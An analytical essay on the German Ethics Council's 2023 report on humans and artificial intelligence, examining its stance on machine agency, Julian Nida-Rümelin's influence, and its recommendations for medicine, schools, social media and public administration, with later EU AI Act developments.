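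The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further than Rammert and separates moral agency from moral responsibility. He counts a system as a moral agent, even if it has no intentions, when it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can adapt the rules it operates by. A hiring program that kept learning from new data could qualify, and would then be "accountable" for an unfair rejection without being "responsible" for it. This means roughly that people could trace the wrong to the program and correct it or switch it off, but blaming it would make no sense.

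The Council objects that Floridi, too, leaves open who is responsible. It suggests assigning responsibility to institutions, such as the company that operates the system. By deliberately deploying it, the company accepted that agency would be spread across people and software, so it has to answer for the results.

The Council admits that these approaches "can certainly come into conflict" with the third chapter. It settles the conflict by keeping the third chapter's strict concept for deciding who acts and who is responsible, and using the sociological theories to describe how machines influence what people do. It concludes that human action is neither fully autonomous nor fully determined, and increasingly takes place in settings that technology has helped to shape.

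This works fairly well for Rammert and Floridi, since both agree with the Council that responsibility requires intentionality and that machines have none. Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "agency", but not all of it, since Floridi also denies the third chapter's principle that whatever can act can also be responsible.

The German Ethics Council omits this conflict from its official English summary. It mentions "different approaches" without naming any, and says that in each of them responsibility continues to rest with people. That is true of Rammert's approach but overstated for actor-network theory, which by the Council's own account leaves the question of responsibility open.

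### How firmly the Council denies machine agency

The Council's denials also vary in strength. Some apply to machines as such, while others apply only to the systems of 2023 or the near future.

| Where | What the Council denies or doubts | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3, on theoretical reason | That AI systems grasp meaning, have intentions or refer to a reality beyond language | "At least" the systems available so far |
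| Chapter 3, on responsibility | That people should treat machines as persons | Now and in the foreseeable future |
| Chapter 3, on the Chinese room | That software understands or decides anything | No limit |
| Chapter 3, conclusion | That machines could have a coherent practice guided by reasons | "Questionable" whether they ever could |
| Chapter 4, on rival theories | That machines are genuine actors | At any rate at the present state of development |

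Nida-Rümelin's statement to the press belongs with the Chinese room, since he set no time limit on what he said about reason and responsibility.

Nida-Rümelin may have written the unqualified passages and more cautious colleagues the rest. The members' recorded dispute over whether machines lack understanding in principle lends this some support, but the arguments also explain part of the pattern. If Searle is right, no program understands anything merely by following rules, however good it becomes, so a time limit would be out of place. Whether people should treat machines as persons depends more on what the machines are like, so it is natural to limit that judgement to foreseeable machines. The qualification in the fourth chapter is more revealing. There the Council repeats the third chapter's conclusion, that machines cannot act because they have no intentions, and adds a limit that Nida-Rümelin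 left out.

### What Grunwald and Simon emphasised

Grunwald defended the third chapter's picture of human beings. He told the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology that the Council makes a strong case for people as "consciously acting beings with intentions and freedom", and he praised the report for starting from a clear image of humanity rather than a list of abstract values. But he worried most about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations more than human judgement. He feared that people would gradually lose their autonomy this way, which could happen whether or not machines have intentions.

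At the press conference, Simon moved quickly past the philosophical differences and called the interplay between people and technology the core of the analysis. In a later interview with Sommer in *Denken bleibt Pflicht*, by then herself a deputy chair of the Council, she complained that people credit language models with understanding or even consciousness, which the models don't have. She said the models produce text from patterns in data, which is "just statistics". She was talking about existing systems and made no claim about what machines could ever be.

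In the same interview, she explained authorship, the report's central term, differently from the third chapter. She told Sommer that the use of AI should expand everyone's options for action, and added that "we also called it authorship". In the third chapter, authorship also involves acting on maxims of one's own.

The fourth chapter's treatment of automation bias depends on this more demanding sense. Suppose that an official may overrule a program's risk score but accepts every score without thinking. The official has as many options as before, but the Council says that such a person reacts more than he or she acts, and so has less authorship. The chapter that shows the least sign of Nida-Rümelin's influence therefore still relies on the concept of authorship for which the Council had cited his book.

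## What does the report recommend in its four fields, and where does his view show?

When the Council turns from philosophy to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, it pays close attention to how AI affects the people who use it and the people subject to its use differently. For example, an official who accepts every risk score without thinking loses authorship of the decision, but the applicant may lose more. Nida-Rümelin presented the findings on schools and public communication to the press, so his influence should be easiest to find there.

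### How the three categories work

In the full text, the Deutscher Ethikrat treats replacement as a decision people make. A hospital or public authority exercises its own authorship when it hands a task to a machine. Expansion and diminution are effects that often affect people who had no part in the decision. Authorship can also shrink unintentionally when people come to depend on a system, adapt their behaviour to it, or lose older options, for example because everyday services now require a smartphone.

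The Council's central ethical question is how delegating a task to AI affects other people, especially those subject to the resulting decisions. Suppose that a welfare office buys a program that sorts applications by risk of fraud. Its managers gain options because they can process more cases and choose which to examine closely. An applicant flagged by the program may face extra checks without learning why, and so can't respond to the reason. The caseworker is spared some routine work but can hardly judge the correlations behind the score. The Council calls this a hidden form of nudging, so the program may diminish authorship even for the caseworker who makes the decision.

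At the press conference, Buyx summed up the result by saying that AI must expand human flourishing, authorship and options for action, must not diminish them, and must not replace people. Taken literally, this rule would forbid the welfare program and much else, since the Council also finds that expanding these things for some people often diminishes them for others. In practice the Council allows many partial replacements and weighs gains against losses, but it has no formula for doing so. Instead, it requires that the people affected know how decisions are made, that somebody be responsible, that the system's workings be traceable, and that somebody watch for creeping dependence. A welfare office could meet all these conditions without settling how much delay for a wrongly flagged applicant is acceptable in exchange for faster service.

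For medicine and schools, the Council also distinguishes degrees of replacement.

| Degree | Example from medicine | Example from schools |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray | A program practises written subtraction with pupils |
| Medium | AI supports several steps in diagnosing and treating prostate cancer | A tutoring system covers larger parts of a subject |
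| Far-reaching | A chatbot offers therapy without a therapist | A program holds conversations as a teacher would |

### Medicine

Early programs for detecting breast cancer failed because they raised too many false alarms, but neural networks did better. The Council cited results in which AI reduced false alarms by 5.7 percent in the United States and 1.2 percent in Britain. In 2023 it still described such systems as under development, and it considered a second expert's opinion essential when a finding was unclear.

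The evidence is now much stronger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent (ecancer, January 2026).

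The Council wrote its fifth medical recommendation for cases like this. If careful studies show that an AI application is superior to conventional methods, all relevant groups of patients should have access to it. The trial doesn't support removing radiologists, because they worked in both groups. It also can't show how well radiologists would read images unaided after ten years of using the software.

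The Council worries that doctors will lose skill in the tasks they delegate. They practise those tasks less, and without their own experience they are more likely to follow the machine blindly. To counter this, the Council recommends further training and software designed to encourage checking. Its example of poor design is a hospital device that looks for bleeding in the brain and reports only yes or no. A probability and a location would give the doctor something to check.

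Accurate but opaque systems are a harder problem. The Council grants that doctors already use devices and treatments whose mechanisms they only partly understand, and it is often satisfied if competent bodies can inspect them. But if a system proposes decisions with serious consequences for survival, the Council says doctors must not use it unless its basic workings can be explained. If a network found tumours better than any alternative and nobody could explain how, the Council might have to both demand access to it and forbid it. The Council leaves it to public debate to decide where to draw the line.

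Psychotherapy is the Council's example of far-reaching replacement. Many people download chatbots that assess their mood and offer exercises, mostly from cognitive behavioural therapy, with no therapist involved. The Council sees advantages in these programs, which are always available and can reach people who live far from a practice. Some people are also less ashamed to confide in a machine. But quality control is poor, and the programs have no link to emergency services if a user is suicidal. Some users may believe that a human is answering, or become emotionally dependent on the program.

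In its ninth medical recommendation, the Council says that fully replacing doctors would endanger patients' well-being and that staff shortages can't justify it. This is plausible for a hospital that wants to spend less on doctors, but less so for therapy programs. Someone with a mild problem and no prospect of a therapist may otherwise get no treatment at all, and in that case a chatbot doesn't replace anyone. The Council reports the argument that such programs are "better than nothing", but none of its nine recommendations deals specifically with programs that people download on their own.

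### Schools

Nida-Rümelin's statement to the press centred on *Lebensautorschaft*, authorship of one's own life, but the chapter on schools doesn't use that word and mentions authorship only in passing, in discussing game-like learning software. The Council writes there about forming a mature and free person capable of responsibility. It also uses *humanum*, a Latin term common in theological ethics, for what is distinctively human. None of the chapter's footnotes cites Nida-Rümelin.

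The substance of the chapter is nevertheless close to his statement. In both, education should give pupils judgement, decisiveness and "orientation knowledge" (Orientierungswissen), which the Council describes as a combination of critically examined facts and reflection on norms. Since his task was to present the Council's text, such agreement is weak evidence that he wrote it. His departures from the text, such as the emphasis on Lebensautorschaft, are more informative. He seems to have restated a chapter with several authors in his own vocabulary.

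Subkraki, the subtraction program in the table, is an example of what the Council wants from a machine. When a child makes a mistake, the program identifies the likely misunderstanding and explains the steps using a similar problem. The child then corrects the original one without help. The Council also cites a study of Snappet, software that sets primary-school pupils exercises matched to their progress and reports the results to their teachers. In 79 schools, pupils who used it had better test results and greater intrinsic motivation after five months.

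The Council considers such narrow tools less problematic in principle than those that take over larger parts of teaching, and it wants stricter evaluation the more a tool replaces. It recommends standardised certification, AI training for teachers, and more trials in everyday school life. It sees particular opportunities for inclusion, for example through a small robot with a camera and microphone that sits at a chronically ill child's desk so that the child can follow the lesson from home and even whisper with classmates.

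The Council rules out fully replacing teachers, in nearly the same words that it uses for doctors. It says that people in both fields need a "personal counterpart" (personales Gegenüber), whom technology can increasingly support but who is still needed to bear responsibility. Buyx presented one of these chapters and Nida-Rümelin the other, so the shared sentence suggests joint editing and isn't evidence that he wrote it.

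The members disagreed most openly about classroom monitoring. Some Chinese schools use cameras, microphones and wearable devices to record pupils' heart rates, facial expressions and social behaviour. The Council grants that analysing lessons could help teachers notice their own prejudices. But pupils who know they are being watched may behave less freely, and many emotion-recognition programs assume that there are six basic emotions that can be read reliably from the face, which researchers dispute.

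All members were sceptical of analysing attention and emotions, and they found it unjustifiable with the technology of the day. Those who opposed a ban would allow future use only if it was scientifically proven to improve learning and its effects on privacy and autonomy were acceptable. The chapter is less balanced than this compromise. A few pages after describing the split, the Council calls such invasive data collection incompatible with its concept of education and concludes that it "must therefore be rejected". The members who opposed a ban can hardly have accepted that argument.

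Nida-Rümelin told the press that comprehensive control in the classroom was undesirable but that continuous feedback to teachers could considerably improve results, a view either camp could have expressed.

According to a footnote, the Council had finished the report's content before ChatGPT came out, so it did not discuss the consequences for schools in detail. This matters for the recommendations on certification, because a school can refuse to buy an uncertified tutoring system but has little control over the chatbot a pupil uses at home. In its more general remarks, the Council does say that people must reconsider which knowledge and skills pupils need because of ChatGPT, and Nida-Rümelin repeated the point.

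### Public communication

Schools used little AI in 2023, but on social media algorithms already decided what each user saw and in what order. They had almost completely replaced human editors for this task. Most platforms earn money from advertising, so they collect data about users' interests and choose content that keeps them on the platform.

The Council traces this through changes at Facebook. In 2006 the news feed showed posts from a user's contacts in chronological order. From 2009 posts with many likes rose to the top, and in 2018 Facebook gave greater reach to posts that people often shared and discussed. According to the Council's summary, many political communications teams then changed the tone of their posts to suit the new criteria. Users can find relevant material faster, but they lose authorship when an algorithm anticipates their judgement of what is relevant and when competition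 for attention changes what politicians say to them.

Content moderation has a similar double effect. Human moderators, often in precarious jobs, look at executions and child abuse and may have only seconds to judge a post. Algorithms can spare them some of this, but are worse at accounting for cultural and social context. Legal incentives can also lead platforms to remove lawful posts (overblocking), so protecting moderators can limit other people's freedom of expression.

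The Council makes ten recommendations for this field, starting with the regulation of social media. It wants platforms to also offer content without personalised selection, and to let users choose to see views that contradict their own. It also proposes considering a European communication infrastructure under public responsibility, alongside the private platforms. A public foundation could run it to keep it independent of the state.

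Here the text comes closer to Nida-Rümelin's concerns than it does in the chapter on schools. The Council writes that the deeper danger lies in what happens to citizens' understanding of themselves as free and mature people, and to their shared search for the better argument, rather than in manipulation or attacks on digital infrastructure. The title of his book *Die gefährdete Rationalität der Demokratie* ("The Endangered Rationality of Democracy") expresses much the same worry.

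Nida-Rümelin was firmer than the Council about the harm from personalised selection. He told the press that it narrows the range of information and opinion. The Council considers such a narrowing plausible but its extent uncertain, because the data are partly unclear or contradictory. He conceded that researchers disagree about how far digital communication endangers democracy.

His closing question about a public infrastructure suggests that the idea mattered to him, but Simon also stressed the need to build and expand alternative infrastructures when she presented the themes that recur across the fields.

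### Public administration

Simon began by questioning the main reason for using decision software in welfare offices and police forces, because nobody has shown that it necessarily leads to better decisions. The data often reflect existing injustices, and a program that seems neutral can entrench them. She also feared that officials in social services would gradually stop asking what help a person needs, which the law requires them to do, and would put avoiding risks or saving money first.

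Predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crime, raises the problem of the individual case most sharply. Simon asked her listeners to imagine software that gives a 99 percent probability that a person will offend. Nobody can know whether a particular person belongs to the remaining one percent. The same is true of a police officer's hunch, so this is an argument against treating any forecast as a fact about an individual. Software increases the scale of the problem, since one faulty program can lead to misjudgments in every office that uses it.

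The Council calls for binding standards of accuracy, non-discrimination and traceability, with outside checks. People affected must have effective rights to inspect decisions and object to them. In its press release, the German Ethics Council (2023) also called for access to the basis of machine decisions, especially those that deeply affect people's lives. The welfare applicant in the earlier example could then learn which data led to the extra checks and correct that data.

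In its chapter on people and technology, the Council considers requiring officials to explain why they followed a program's suggestion, as a further safeguard. Otherwise, offices might demand reasons only from officials who depart from the suggestion, which would make it easier to agree. The idea fits Nida-Rümelin's emphasis on reasons, although the chapter otherwise shows little of his influence.

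### Which recommendations need the claim that machines cannot act?

Most of the recommendations would stand without his view. Even if the breast cancer software had intentions, patients would still need representative training data, certification and doctors who check the results, much as they need licensing and second opinions for human doctors, who certainly act. The demands for privacy and for ways to object to official decisions also rest on what can happen to people, regardless of what happens inside the machine.

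The warnings against treating machines as if they had minds do depend on the third chapter, because if a machine did have a mind, attributing one to it would not be a mistake. The Council considers this mistake especially dangerous for children who learn from a robot with a face and a voice. Even if the robot had a mind, though, children might still become too attached to it.

The rejection of fully replacing doctors and teachers is less clear. The Council argues partly that patients and pupils need someone who bears responsibility, which presupposes that machines can't. But even if only people can be responsible, the responsible person need not be in the room. The Council's own reasoning about institutions implies that a hospital could answer for an automated treatment because it chose to use it. The Council therefore needs its other argument, that trust and understanding grow between people,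 to show that each patient needs a doctor and each class a teacher. That argument is partly empirical, and it may hold for a frightened cancer patient but not for someone practising vocabulary.

The dispute over classroom monitoring suggests the same conclusion. Both camps endorsed the same account of human action but disagreed about whether to ban the technology.

### Later law and a new Opinion

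In 2023 the Council wrote that the EU's planned AI Act would have to assign responsibility concretely to regulate effectively. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the finished Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. This is largely what those in favor of a ban wanted on one of the Council's disputed points. The article does not mention attention, so it doesn't settle the whole dispute.

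The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as grading pupils and deciding on public benefits, do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will therefore bind German schools and welfare offices more than four years after the Council made its corresponding recommendations.

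The Council returned to the subject of children and adolescents on 11 June 2026 with a separate Opinion, *Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung von Kindern und Jugendlichen in der digitalen Welt* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026), on protecting them in the digital world and enabling them to take part in it. Nida-Rümelin had left the Council two years earlier.
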